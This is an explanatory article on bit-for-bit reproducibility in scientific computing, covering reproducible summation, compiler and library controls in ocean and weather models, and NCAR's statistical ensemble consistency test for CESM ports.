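The guarantee extends to linear algebra, which consists mostly of sums of products. A dot product stays reproducible if every machine rounds each product the same way before adding it. For more accuracy, the program can split each product into its rounded value and its rounding error and add both. Matrix products and vector lengths can be built from reproducible dot products, and ReproBLAS's developers have also made a standard factorization of tall, narrow matrices reproducible.

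For binned sums, everyone must also use the same number of bins, bin width and number format. In the example above, a party with one bin gets 1.66 and a party with two gets 1.6552, although both have followed the method correctly. Exact sums require agreement only on the format and the rounding rule, because the mathematical definition of a correctly rounded sum doesn't involve bins or accumulators. Two teams can therefore write different programs independently and still get the same bits. Ahrens and colleagues give contracts as one reason for wanting reproducible sums, for example when several parties must agree on a simulation of a building's safety in an earthquake. If such a contract relies on binned sums, it should specify K, W and the format.

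The compiler must also not simplify floating-point arithmetic as if it were exact. If it did, it would reduce (150.00 + x) − 150.00 to x and remove the rounding that the bins rely on. It would also break TwoSum by replacing s with zero, which is its value in exact algebra.

Very large numbers can also make the result depend on order, because a partial sum can overflow even if the total is small. Let X be just below the largest number the format can hold. An ordinary sum of X, X, 1, −X and −X can return infinity, minus infinity, "not a number", 0, or the correct answer, 1, depending on the order. The 2020 version of the binned sum prevents such overflows until the final rounding. If an input is "not a number", the result always is too, but its bits may differ because the IEEE standard allows several patterns.

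The hardest limit for AI computations is in the hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices on special units called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks and add up the products within a single instruction. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software can choose how to chain these instructions but can't change the order of the additions inside one. Even a common order wouldn't guarantee identical results, since vendors' matrix units round intermediate results differently, according to Rhyner and colleagues. A program can't put bins inside a tensor core, but it can do the additions elsewhere on the chip, which is slower, or, as in CertiSum, make sure that the tensor core has nothing to round. The CertiSum approach works only if the tensor core returns a sum unchanged whenever binary32 can represent it exactly, which its proof has to assume.

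## Keeping a climate model identical to the last bit

Reproducible sums alone don't make a climate model reproducible, because most of the model consists of ordinary formulas for each grid cell, and a compiler can translate these in ways that change the last bit. To keep the model's results identical, developers also have to control the compiler, the mathematical libraries and the way the model divides its grid among processors. They then have to rerun the model regularly to check that the results still match, because any update can change them.

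### Options that stop the compiler from rearranging arithmetic

Even a program that runs on a single processor can give different answers in different runs. *Optimisation of weather applications on Power and x86 architectures* (Thomas, 2012) demonstrated this with a dot product, a loop that multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Vector units work best on data whose memory address is a multiple of 16 or 32 bytes, so Intel's compiler split the loop into three parts. The first handled numbers one at a time until it reached such an address, the second handled several at once, and the third handled the leftovers. The operating system may put the lists at a different address in each run, which changes how the numbers are grouped and can therefore change the answer.

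The GNU compiler left the same loop in its written order, even with vector instructions switched on. Intel's did so only when told to. Thomas, who worked for IBM and gave his talk at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recommended a set of "(sort of) safe" options for the Intel compiler:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-fp-model precise` | Does not use vector instructions for sums and other reductions |
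| `-assume protect_parens` | Follows the parentheses in the source code |
| `-prec-div`, `-prec-sqrt` | Avoids fast approximations of division and square root |
| `-no-ftz` | Keeps subnormal numbers instead of setting them to zero |
| `-nolib-inline` | Does not replace calls to the mathematical library with the compiler's own optimized code |

A programmer can also replace the routine that allocates memory with one that always returns an aligned address. The groups are then the same in every run, and the loop can keep its vector instructions.

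### Parentheses and fused operations

The Fortran standard requires compilers to respect parentheses, so a programmer can use them to set the order of operations in a short calculation. But Adcroft, Hallberg and Ward (2020) warn in *Verification and Validation of MOM6* that compilers don't always comply. Intel's Fortran compiler respects parentheses only with the option in the table. The GNU compiler respects them by default, but not at its most aggressive optimization setting, `-Ofast`.

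The ocean model MOM6 has an unusually strict rule for the order of operations. If you turn the grid and everything on it, including coastlines and winds, by 90 degrees, the model must return the same bits, turned by 90 degrees. Suppose a formula averages the four corners of a cell, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. If the code computes (A + B) + (C + D), it adds up the rows first. After a quarter turn, the same code adds up the original columns first, which may round differently. Adding the diagonals instead, as (A + D) + (B + C), avoids this problem, because a quarter turn only swaps the two diagonals, and swapping the two terms of an addition never changes its result.

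Fused multiply-add (FMA) breaks this symmetry. An example is a×b − c×d, where each product belongs to one direction of the grid. If all four numbers are 1.01, the three-digit computer from the first section rounds both products to 1.02 when it uses separate instructions, and the difference is 0. If the compiler fuses the first product with the subtraction, the result is 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001, while fusing the second gives −0.0001. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn swaps the two products, but the compiled code still fuses whichever product is in the same position.

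MOM6's developers debated how to handle this in 2024. One option is to write (a×b) − (c×d), so that a compiler that respects parentheses must round both products before subtracting. After a community meeting on 26 February, one developer searched the code for expressions where FMA would probably break the symmetry. The developer estimated in a GitHub discussion, *Practical limits of bit reproducibility*, that 591 lines needed extra parentheses, not counting the ice-sheet code. Another participant asked whether the project would delay a contribution if one reviewer's machine produced different results.

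Adding the parentheses may not be enough. Krotkiewski (2015), in *Parentheses not honored when using FMA*, reported to the GNU compiler's help list that the compiler had ignored them in such a difference of two products. His C code tested which side of a line a point lies on, so a tiny nonzero result in place of zero can give the wrong answer. Fortran programmers aren't sure what the parentheses mean. A forum poll, *How much meaning do Fortran users ascribe to parentheses?*, asked whether `(A*B)+C` forces the processor to round twice or still allows FMA.

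The simpler solution is to switch FMA off for the whole program. *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models* lists this among the rules for MOM6. It takes one compiler option instead of 591 edits, but the model then can't use an instruction that gives modern processors, especially GPUs, much of their speed.

### Keeping the same mathematical library

Control over the compiler doesn't extend to the libraries that the program calls. Ward, Hallberg and Adcroft (2023), in *The MOM6 Development Cycle*, give an example from the GNU C library. An ocean model uses 2Ω sin(latitude), where Ω is the speed of the Earth's rotation, to compute how that rotation deflects currents. At 48 degrees, version 2.22 of the library gave 0.000108381727637274115 and version 2.26 gave 0.000108381727637274128. These are neighbouring binary64 numbers, but in a chaotic ocean the difference is enough to produce different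 eddies.

Such a change can affect a program that nobody has recompiled. Most programs are dynamically linked, which means that the binary, the finished file of machine instructions, contains the names of the libraries it needs but not their code. When the program starts, the operating system's loader finds the files with those names and connects them to the program. On another machine, or on the same machine after a software update, the same binary may therefore get a different version of the sine function.

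The UK Met Office discussed this in a 2025 talk, *Bit-reproducibility in UK Met Office Weather and Climate Applications*. Two of its three studies examined whether a binary can move to another machine and still return the same results, and much of the talk covers how the loader finds libraries. A binary can contain a list of directories to search, called the RPATH. Without one, the loader relies on the user's settings and the machine's defaults, which can differ between systems. The Met Office found that the loader chose libraries more consistently with a Cray setting, `CRAY_ADD_RPATH=yes`, which writes the locations of Cray's libraries into the binary. However, the standard mathematical library is usually in one of the operating system's own directories, so a system update can still replace it.

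The same library file can produce different bits on different machines, because many libraries, such as Intel's MKL, run different code on different processors. The Met Office's third study compared two generations of AMD processors, Milan and the newer Genoa. Cray's libraries have settings, such as `CRAYLIBS_ARCH_OVERRIDE=x86-milan`, that make them use the Milan code on any processor. Similarly, with Intel's compiler, Wiesenberger and colleagues got identical results from their plasma code across platforms only after adding `-fimf-arch-consistency=true`, which makes the mathematical functions give consistent results on different processors.

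Adcroft and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1991 video game for the Super Nintendo. In the game's opening demonstration, a biplane lands safely on earlier cartridges but crashes on later ones, although the program and the recorded input are the same. The manufacturer had revised the cartridge's math coprocessor, changing the order of some arithmetic to make the results more accurate.

### Functions with only one correct result

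Pinning a math library means everyone uses the same approximations. If the functions are correctly rounded, the choice of library doesn't affect the results, because each combination of input and rounding rule has exactly one correct result.

Suppose the three-digit computer needs exp(x), whose exact value is 2.72496, just below the midpoint between 2.72 and 2.73. One library computes 2.7248 internally and returns 2.72. Another computes 2.7251 and returns 2.73. Both approximations are very good, but only the first result is correctly rounded.

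A correctly rounded routine also tracks how large its error could be. If it computes 2.7251 with an error of at most 0.0003, the exact value lies between 2.7248 and 2.7254. This interval contains 2.725, the midpoint between 2.72 and 2.73, so the exact value could round to either one. The routine then computes exp(x) again with more digits and gets, say, 2.72496 with an error of at most 0.00001. The whole interval now lies below the midpoint, so the routine returns 2.72.

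The second computation is slow but rarely necessary. If the first is accurate to ten binary digits beyond the format, it determines the correct rounding for all but about one input in 500. It is hard to know how many digits the second computation needs in the worst case. For binary64, Vincent Lefèvre and Jean-Michel Muller searched for the inputs whose results come closest to a midpoint, and crlibm, a library developed in Lyon in the 2000s, relies on such searches to guarantee its rounding. CORE-MATH, a more recent project led by Paul Zimmermann and colleagues, writes correctly rounded routines for existing mathematical libraries to adopt. In binary32, developers can check a function with one argument on all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

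If both versions of the GNU library had rounded the sine correctly, the two values for 48 degrees would have been identical. But correct rounding removes only this source of differences. If one compiler uses FMA to compute the argument of the sine and another doesn't, the arguments can differ, and so can their sines.

MOM6's developers avoid exponentials, cube roots and sines where they can, which helped when they began moving the model to GPUs. *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models* reports that the CPU and the GPU returned identical bits as long as the same compiler built both versions, fused multiply-add (FMA) was off, any reductions were hand-coded, and the code used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The team had trouble matching results when it reached a part of the model that uses those functions.

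One solution is to use the same source code everywhere for functions such as sin, cos and exp. LoicReynier, in *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, adapted routines that Arteaga and colleagues had published in 2014. With FMA off, the routines gave the same bits with Intel, GNU, NVIDIA and AMD compilers, on x86 and ARM processors, and on three generations of NVIDIA GPU and one AMD GPU. They took three to four times as long as the standard functions. A second developer in the thread, who was porting a weather model, used the same routines and got matching results on processor and GPU. Unlike correct rounding, this solution works only if everyone uses these routines.

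### Changing the number of processors

A weather service may run its model on 1,000 processors one day and 2,000 the next, and it wants the same forecast either way. *Batch 1* (Mengaldo, 2016) describes how ECMWF handles this in LAITRI, a small interpolation program that it extracted from its forecast model to test new hardware. Like the full model, LAITRI must return identical bits when the number of processes or threads changes, provided that the compiler options and the linear algebra library are suitable. ECMWF built it with three compilers, and the results were identical for every combination of processes and threads it tried. The Cray compiler needed four special options, Intel's needed `-fp-model precise` and one more, and the GNU compiler needed none beyond its ordinary optimization level, `-O2`.

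ECMWF accepts that these conservative options make the model slower. But it let the hardware makers who used LAITRI as a benchmark choose faster options, as long as the same executable returned the same bits each time it ran on the same input. ECMWF doesn't expect identical bits from different hardware. For another of these small programs, it asks only that the largest error stay within about a factor of ten of a published value, which is around 2 × 10⁻¹² for a global grid with 9 km spacing.

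The Met Office has also required bit-identical results from its climate runs. *Performance analysis and Optimisation of the Met Unified Model* (2015) reports that the default compiler options enforced this in every run on a Cray XC30. Each process holds one rectangle of the grid and a border up to eight cells wide, copied from its neighbours. The paper also reports that adding processes shrinks the rectangles until the borders overlap, and then the results no longer match, whatever the compiler options.

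A model that consists of several coupled programs has more places where bit-for-bit reproducibility can fail. EC-Earth 4, a European climate model, uses a separate program called a coupler to pass heat, water and momentum between the atmosphere and the ocean. EC-Earth's *Additional information* warns that changing the number of processes can alter the order in which the coupler computes global sums. The coupler has an option that prevents this, but the extra computing time is "large and often unreasonable". More surprisingly, changing how often the atmosphere model sends its fields to the output program can also change the results. The documentation lists the mathematical libraries as the suspected cause. In tests at ECMWF, a strict setting for Intel's MKL library removed the difference, but EC-Earth doesn't guarantee that it always will.

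### Why some developers insist on identical bits

MOM6's developers use bit-identical results mainly to find mistakes. In *Self-consistency Testing in the MOM6 Ocean Model in Support of Open Development*, Hallberg, Adcroft and Ward (2020) observe that nobody can prove an ocean model right, but showing that it contradicts itself proves it wrong. They therefore look for changes that should make no difference and check that the model's output stays identical to the last bit.

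Splitting the ocean between two processors should not change the results. Neither should stopping a run halfway and restarting it from the saved state, or filling unused memory with "not a number" values, which spread through the results if the program reads a variable before setting it. The quarter turn described above is another such test. Each test compares two runs of the same code on the same machine, so it needs no stored reference and works on any machine, even though the bits may differ between machines.

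The most ingenious test looks for errors in physical units. MOM6 can multiply every length by a power of two, say 2ᴸ, and every time by another, 2ᵀ. Velocities then grow by 2^(L−T) and accelerations by 2^(L−2T). The rule for updating a velocity, new u = old u + Δt × F, where F is an acceleration, becomes

2^(L−T) · new u = 2^(L−T) · old u + (2ᵀ · Δt) × (2^(L−2T) · F).

Every term has grown by the same factor. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so it causes no rounding as long as the result stays within the format's normal range. When the program divides the factors out at the end, it should get exactly the original bits, but it won't if somebody has added a length to a velocity.

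One mistake of this kind was a line that should have added half of a mixing coefficient, `0.5*KS_extra`. A doubled asterisk made it `0.5**KS_extra`, which in Fortran means one half raised to the power of the coefficient. The developers noticed it while preparing the code for the unit test, before the test could catch it. Adcroft and colleagues also show a formula with a plus sign in one grid direction and a minus sign in the other, the sort of error that the quarter turn exposes. By June 2020, they had found and fixed more than 40 bugs.

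A second group of tests checks that a new version of MOM6 gives the same answers as the old one. The laboratory where the model originated runs more than 60 configurations with each of three compilers, which takes about half an hour on 30 nodes of a supercomputer. It then compares a few global quantities, mainly the ocean's total energy printed to full precision. Two different simulations could in principle have exactly the same energy, but Adcroft and colleagues consider this check sufficient in nearly all cases.

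All these tests are appealing because nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. To set a tolerance, you need to know how far rounding errors can grow in the part of the model being tested, and the test will still miss any mistake smaller than the tolerance. When results must match to the last bit, every unexpected difference is a reason to look for a bug. *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models* is by someone who came to MOM6 from quantum chemistry, where small differences are normal. He at first found the rule an "extreme handicap" but came to appreciate it. Thomas called bitwise reproducibility a great debugging aid.

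It's hard to say how many of the 40 bugs could be found only by checking for identical bits. A wrong sign usually changes the results by far more than rounding does, so a test with a tolerance would probably have caught some of them. An exact comparison is better at catching small errors and errors that rarely affect the results.

A bit-for-bit comparison covers only the cases that somebody runs. *ASCEND* (2026) describes how AI agents sped up r.avaflow, a program that simulates landslides and avalanches, by dividing its main loops among several threads. The new version's output had to match the serial version's bit for bit. The agents also repaired a defect in the original program. The defect changed the results of a production run, but on the test case the original and repaired versions returned identical output.

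### When a new version cannot match the old one

Developers can't check a rewritten model bit for bit against the old code if the new system does arithmetic in a different order. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used AI coding tools to translate the ocean and sea-ice model FESOM2 from Fortran to C and then to Python. The new version uses JAX, a framework that compiles Python code for GPUs and can compute how a result depends on each input.

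They compared the new code with the C version one routine at a time. Routines that treat each grid point separately, or only read values from neighbouring points, had to agree to within a relative difference of about 10⁻¹⁵. Routines that add up contributions had to agree only to within about 10⁻¹², because JAX adds them in a different order.

For later changes to the Python version, Koldunov and colleagues went back to exact comparison. An automatic test reruns the default configuration and fails if a single bit differs from a stored reference run. This works only on one device, because the order of the global sums can vary on several GPUs, where results agree only to within rounding error. To check the code that splits the model across GPUs, the developers run it on a single GPU, where it must return the same bits as the unsplit version. This separates programming mistakes from the effects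 of a different summation order, but it can't reveal mistakes that appear only when several GPUs exchange data.

These checks all missed one serious error. An early version slowly lost fresh water because of a mistake in the step that balances the global water budget. Each routine had passed its own test, but two of them did not fit together correctly. Comparing new results with a stored reference run would not have revealed the mistake if the reference run contained it too, because the two would have matched exactly. The error showed up only as a drift in salinity over decades of simulated time.

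Koldunov and colleagues therefore also simulated the years 1958 to 2019 with both the corrected Python version and the Fortran original, and compared the statistics. The two versions' average sea-surface temperatures differed by 0.004 °C (root mean square), whereas each differed from observations by 0.61 °C. This is strong evidence that the translation is faithful, but it required two 62-year simulations and a judgment about which differences matter.

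### What it costs

Thomas tentatively estimated the slowdown from his safe Intel options at "10-15-20 % ?". The slowdown depends on the program and the compiler, and most of all on how much the program gains from vector instructions and FMA.

*ASCEND* reports newer timings for r.avaflow. With 16 threads, the ordinary build took 86 seconds. A build with stronger optimization and newer processor instructions was about 27% faster, but the agents rejected it because the compiler had introduced FMA and the bits changed. A build with the same options but without FMA took 73.8 seconds and still returned the right bits, so much of the speedup seems to have come from the other optimizations. Keeping identical bits therefore probably sacrifices less speed than the full 27% that *ASCEND* attributes to it.

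The restrictions may matter more than the lost speed. A team that requires bit-identical results can't freely adopt a faster library, a new compiler version or the latest processor instructions. For example, a team that makes a Genoa processor run the library code for Milan gives up the wider vector instructions that Genoa added. Developers also spend time keeping results identical, as the estimate of 591 lines shows.

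MOM6's developers limit these burdens by not requiring the same answers everywhere. Ward and colleagues allow results to differ between processor types, compilers and libraries, and under aggressive optimization, although they try to keep such differences rare. According to Hallberg and colleagues, the stored answers for their regression tests are valid only for one computer and one version of the compiler. When the computing center replaces that computer, the developers have to produce new answers on the new one. These will differ from the old answers in at least the last bits, so a bit-for-bit comparison can't show whether anything worse has changed.

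## The ensemble consistency test

NCAR can rarely rely on a bit-for-bit comparison when it changes CESM or moves it to another machine. According to Baker (2024), in *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development*, CESM returns identical bits only if the model version, compiler, compiler options, message-passing library, settings, starting state and hardware all stay the same, which she says is "not typically the case!"

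NCAR therefore uses a statistical test that it introduced in 2015. The developers run the model many times on a trusted machine and measure how much the runs differ. They then check whether a few runs from the new machine fall within that scatter.

### Earlier ways to check a port

In 1997, Rosinski and Williamson published a way to check a port (the move of a program to a different machine or software environment) with little computation, by comparing how fast rounding differences grow. UCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM to machine*, a help page for an older NCAR atmosphere model, gives the rule. Developers run the model twice on a trusted machine, with a minimal change to the starting state in the second run. A run on the new machine should diverge from the trusted machine's run no faster than those two runs diverge from each other. For example, if the two trusted runs are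 10⁻¹⁰ degrees apart after two simulated days and the new machine's run is 10⁻⁶ degrees away, rounding alone can't explain the difference.

The test took only a few simulated days, but according to CESM's documentation, it did not exercise all of the code used in real simulations. It stopped working with CAM5, a later version of the atmosphere model. CAM5's parameterizations magnify tiny changes so strongly that, according to Baker and colleagues, the differences exceeded the limits within the first few time steps.

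The alternative was to run the model on the new machine, typically for 400 simulated years, compare the output with the same simulation from a trusted machine, and give the results to a senior climate scientist for approval. Baker and colleagues call this "not overly rigorous". It also took a lot of computing time. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) write in *The ensemble consistency test* that a climate-length run of CESM can easily take hundreds of thousands of core hours, where a core hour is one processor core working for one hour.

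The scientist also had no definite criterion for deciding whether the change of machine had changed the climate because, as Baker points out, nobody has clearly defined "climate-changing". NCAR replaced this question with one that a program can check, namely whether a statistical test can tell the new output from the old.

### What developers gain without identical bits

NCAR's main argument for statistical consistency is that it lets developers make the model faster. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue in *Nine time steps* that if results don't have to be bit-for-bit identical, developers can optimize the code more aggressively, adopt more efficient algorithms and use machines that mix different kinds of processors.

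Two of the code changes tested passed NCAR's test, although a developer who insists on identical bits would have to reject them because they alter the rounding. In one, the program computes the inverse of a number once and then multiplies by it, which is faster than dividing each time. In the other, it computes the saturation pressure of water vapor in single precision instead of double.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues add that the spread of GPUs will make bit-identical results even harder, if not impossible, to achieve. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since MOM6's developers have achieved such results for parts of their ocean model. To do so, they had to give up fused multiply-add (FMA) and avoid standard mathematical functions.

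In return, the test detects only changes that stand out from the model's normal scatter, so it has to measure that scatter well.

### Reducing a simulated year to 120 numbers

The first version of the test, CESM-ECT, used NCAR's Yellowstone supercomputer with an Intel compiler as its reference configuration, whose results the developers accept as the standard. There they ran an ensemble of 151 one-year simulations that differed only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperatures. The spread among these runs is the model's internal variability, which comes from its chaotic behavior alone.

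One year is too short to establish a climate, but long enough for the tiny changes to spread through the whole atmosphere. The runs total 151 simulated years, well below 400. They can also be done in parallel, each taking a couple of hours on fewer than a thousand cores, whereas a 400-year simulation has to compute one year after another.

By default, the atmosphere model writes out 134 variables, such as temperature, humidity and cloud cover. Baker and colleagues dropped 14 that were redundant or never varied. They averaged each of the other 120 over the year at every grid point, and then over the globe, giving larger grid cells more weight. This reduces a simulated year on a grid with 48,602 columns and 30 levels to 120 numbers, and discards all information about where and when something happened.

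These numbers have different units and sizes, so the program standardizes each one by subtracting the ensemble's mean for that variable and dividing by the ensemble's standard deviation. If the global temperature averages 287.00 kelvin across the ensemble with a standard deviation of 0.05 kelvin, a run with 287.10 kelvin gets a value of 2.

### Principal components

The simplest test would check whether each of the 120 values lies within the ensemble's usual range, but it would be hard to work out how often a sound model would fail. Baker and colleagues found that 52 of the variables were highly correlated, so a single chance deviation could show up in dozens of them at once.

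Checking variables separately would also miss impossible combinations. Price-Broncucia and colleagues give the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds, each of which might be normal by itself.

Principal component analysis solves both problems by replacing the variables with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. Take just two standardized variables, cloud cover c and rainfall r, with a correlation of 0.9. Their principal components are

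(c + r)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and (c − r)/√2, with a variance of 0.1.

The first component is large when both variables are high. The second measures the difference between them, which is normally small. Suppose a new run has c = −1.5 and r = 1.5. Both values are less than two standard deviations from the mean, so neither looks suspicious. The first component is 0, which is also normal. The second is −2.12, which is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean because its standard deviation is only √0.1 = 0.316.

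With 120 variables, the program computes the covariance matrix of the standardized values, which shows how each pair of variables varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix provide the weights. If P is the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns and v is the list of a run's standardized values, the run's scores are s = Pᵀv. The scores are ordered by decreasing variance. In the CESM ensemble, the first component accounts for about 21% of the total variance and the second for about 17%. The method needs more runs than variables, so the ensemble had to have more than 120 runs.

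Baker and colleagues kept 50 of the 120 components, a number that had been enough to detect errors in their trials. Analysts usually keep only the first few, because these contain most of the variation. Doing so here could miss an error in a component that hardly varies when the model is working correctly, as in the example of clouds and rain.

### How a new machine passes or fails

To test a new machine, a user runs the model on it three times for one simulated year, each time with a different tiny change to the starting temperatures. The program standardizes the results with the ensemble's means and standard deviations and computes 50 scores for each run. A score is out of range if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The new machine fails if the same three or more scores are out of range in at least two of the three runs.

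NCAR's software engineers create the ensemble on the trusted machine and publish a summary file with the means, standard deviations and weights, so users don't need to create their own. The engineers make a new ensemble whenever a scientific change to the model is known to alter its climate, which happened several times a year in 2015. Users can also upload their three runs to a web server that does the comparison, according to ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, part of the documentation of the software that sets up CESM runs.

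### How often a sound model fails

Even a correct port sometimes fails the test by chance, and the share of correct results that the test rejects is its false alarm rate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues show how to calculate this rate if the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the components are independent and the ensemble's standard deviations are exactly right.

A Gaussian score lies more than two standard deviations from its mean with probability

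r = 2Φ(−2) = 0.0455,

where Φ(−2) is the probability of being at least two standard deviations below the mean. With 50 components, a sound run therefore has 2.3 scores out of range on average, and about 40% of sound runs have three or more. A single run would be a poor basis for this rule.

Requiring the same component to be out of range in at least two of three runs makes chance failures much rarer. The probability for one component is

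p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.0060.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two runs can be out of range, and the second covers all three runs. The number of such components among 50 follows a binomial distribution. It is 0 with a probability of 73.9%, 1 with 22.4% and 2 with 3.3%. The remainder is the false alarm rate:

1 − Σ C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.35%, where k runs from 0 to 2.

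A sound port should therefore fail about once in 290 tests, or 0.3% of the time. Baker and colleagues chose their settings through a simulation study rather than this formula, trying many combinations and picking one with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The two figures are close, and some difference is expected because real scores are not exactly Gaussian and their standard deviations are only estimated.

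They kept the rate low on purpose. The ensemble's variation comes only from changing the starting temperature, and they suspected that harmless changes of compiler or machine might add more. A stricter test would have rejected more of those harmless changes.

### Trials with known answers

Baker and colleagues first tried five changes that should affect only rounding. They switched off compiler optimization, moved to a newer Intel compiler, used compilers from two other makers, and ran the atmosphere model without dividing its work among threads. All five passed. The GNU compiler came closest to failing, with two components out of range in at least two runs.

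They then changed 11 settings that climate scientists expected to affect the climate, one at a time. Ten of these changes failed the test, most by a wide margin. Lowering the minimum humidity at which low clouds form by only 5%, from 0.8975 to 0.85, put 44 of the 50 components out of range. Lowering dust emissions by 18% put nine out of range, still three times the limit.

Five passes are too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Even a test that wrongly rejected one sound port in ten would pass all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The ten failures are better evidence, but most were so clear that they don't show how small a change the test can detect.

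The 11th change, called NU, passed with only one component out of range. The developers lowered the setting of the same name by 10%. It controls horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small-scale differences between neighbouring parts of the atmosphere. Changing it affects extremes, such as heavy precipitation, but not the average of the smoothed field. For example, if three places get 0, 12 and 0 mm of rain, more smoothing might change those amounts to 2, 8 and 2 mm. The heaviest rainfall drops by a third, but the average stays at 4 mm, and the test uses only the average.

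The test soon proved useful when the developers replaced CESM's sea-ice model with a new version that was not supposed to change the climate, though nobody knew whether it did. On Yellowstone, the old version had passed with all three compilers, and at most one component was out of range. The new version failed with all three, with 19 or 20 components out of range. An investigation found several errors in the mode that uses a prescribed ice cover, which the ice model's own tests had missed.

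### Nine time steps instead of a year

With an ensemble, a test may not need to run the model for a year, because it can compare a new run with the model's actual spread at any moment, however large. Milroy and colleagues report that most people thought a short test couldn't work with CAM5, because its runs spread apart so quickly. The older test had looked at the first few steps and failed, but it had compared the spread with the size of rounding errors.

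They ran the model twice for 11 steps, once with a tiny change to the starting temperature and once without. By step ten, the global averages of nearly all variables agreed to only a few digits. In another 30 perturbed runs, most variables had a measurable but limited spread after about nine steps. The model computes some variables only at certain steps, and step nine was the last in the first comparison at which it computed all of them. Nine 30-minute steps cover 4.5 hours of simulated time.

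The short test uses the same method as the one-year test, but with global averages at the ninth step instead of averages over the year. It uses 108 of the 134 variables that the model writes out. The developers dropped 17 that were redundant or never varied, and another nine, mostly measures of dust and other airborne particles, that don't change during the first 45 steps.

To choose the size of the ensemble, Milroy and colleagues created 801 short runs on the reference configuration. They drew 100 random ensembles of each size they tested, from 100 to 750 runs. For each ensemble, they drew 100 sets of 30 from the remaining runs, treated each set as if it came from a new machine, and tested all 4,060 ways of choosing three runs from it. All the runs came from the same configuration, so every failure was a false alarm. They chose 350, the smallest size for which the median false alarm rate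 was below 0.5% and the rates varied little.

A short run takes about one seventieth of the computing time of a one-year run, so an ensemble of 350 short runs takes about as much computing time as five one-year runs. The original ensemble needed 151 one-year runs.

The ten changes that had failed before now failed for all 4,060 choices of three runs. The five harmless changes failed for at most 0.1% of them. The short test also detected changes in the land model, such as a lower carbon dioxide concentration, because the land and the atmosphere exchange data every half hour.

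The short test and the one-year test sometimes give different results. For each of seven changes, the table shows the share of three-run tests that failed, based on 30 runs with each test.

| Change | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method for air motion | 2.5% | 100% |
| Substances carried by the air moved less often | 1.8% | 100% |
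| Surface made to reflect no sunlight north of 57°N | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Drainage coefficient of the soil multiplied by 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| Horizontal diffusion lowered by 10% (NU) | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice made to reflect no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |

The first three changes affect clouds or small, fast waves within hours, but they shouldn't affect the long-term climate. The short test rejects them anyway, so a user who relied on it alone would waste time looking for an error.

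Milroy and colleagues designed the next two errors to escape the short test. The runs start on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sunlight, so how much the surface there reflects makes no difference at first. The drainage coefficient affects only deep soil in the first hours, and the effects take months to reach the atmosphere. The team had also asked climate scientists and software engineers for realistic changes that would pass the short test and fail the long one, but none of the suggested changes did both.

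The last two cases show the advantage of testing early. The short test detects NU every time. A set of 30 one-year runs showed that NU fails the original test in about a third of cases, so its pass in 2015 was partly luck. The darker glacier ice affects only 0.36% of the grid cells, and the researchers had expected it to pass both tests. After nine steps, it had clearly changed the global averages of several variables that measure sunlight. A year later, the atmosphere had responded differently in different regions, and the averages hid most of the difference.

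Milroy and colleagues recommend running the short test first and accepting the port if it passes. If it fails, the user runs the one-year test, and a second failure confirms the first. If the one-year test passes, the change may be irrelevant to the climate, like the new random number generator, or it may need more than a year to show its full effect, as they expect of NU. The user has to know what the change does to tell these cases apart, so the test still requires some expert judgment.

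### Settings for other models

For years, only CESM's developers used the test, partly because they had chosen some of its settings by trial and error. Price-Broncucia and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing these settings and applied it to MPAS-A, a global atmosphere model, and to a newer version of CESM.

It starts with a large experimental ensemble that has ten times as many runs as the model has usable output variables. MPAS-A has 43 such variables, so its ensemble had 430 runs.

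The next step is to determine the run length. At first, the small change in temperature has barely affected the other variables, and many variables don't follow a Gaussian distribution across the ensemble. As the change spreads, more variables do. The developers apply the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for this, after each time step and set the run length at the point where the number of variables that fail levels off. For MPAS-A, this was 12 time steps of 12 minutes each.

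They then keep as many principal components as they need to account for 95% of the variance. This number depends on the size of the ensemble, because a small ensemble gives a distorted picture of the components. If λᵢ is the true variance of component i, the average estimate from n runs is approximately

λᵢ · [1 + (1/n) · Σ λⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ)], where the sum covers all other components j.

Every term of the sum is positive for the component with the largest variance, so its estimate is too high, and negative for the component with the smallest variance, so its estimate is too low. With 20 runs in the example of clouds and rain, the smaller component's estimated variance would average about 0.095 instead of 0.1. With a hundred variables, the sum has far more terms and the error can be much larger.

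If the test overestimates a component's variance, it accepts too wide a range and can miss real changes, while if it underestimates the variance, sound runs fall out of range too often. These errors don't offset each other, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues found no reliable correction, so they use a larger ensemble. For MPAS-A, the number of components needed stopped rising at 26 once the ensemble had 200 runs.

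The last step is to set the threshold. With 26 components and a threshold of two standard deviations, the formula above gives a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. The newer version of CESM has 275 usable variables and needs 130 components, so about 4.4% of sound ports would fail at the same threshold. The developers therefore raised the threshold to 2.24, which lowers the calculated rate to 0.2% and leaves some room for the errors that the formula ignores. They then measured the actual rate by testing runs from the experimental ensemble against random subsets of the rest. The measured rate fell to about 0.5% with 1,800 runs.

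| Version of the test | Variables | Run length | Components | Threshold (standard deviations) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESM, 2015 | 120 | 1 year | 50 | 2.0 | 151 runs |
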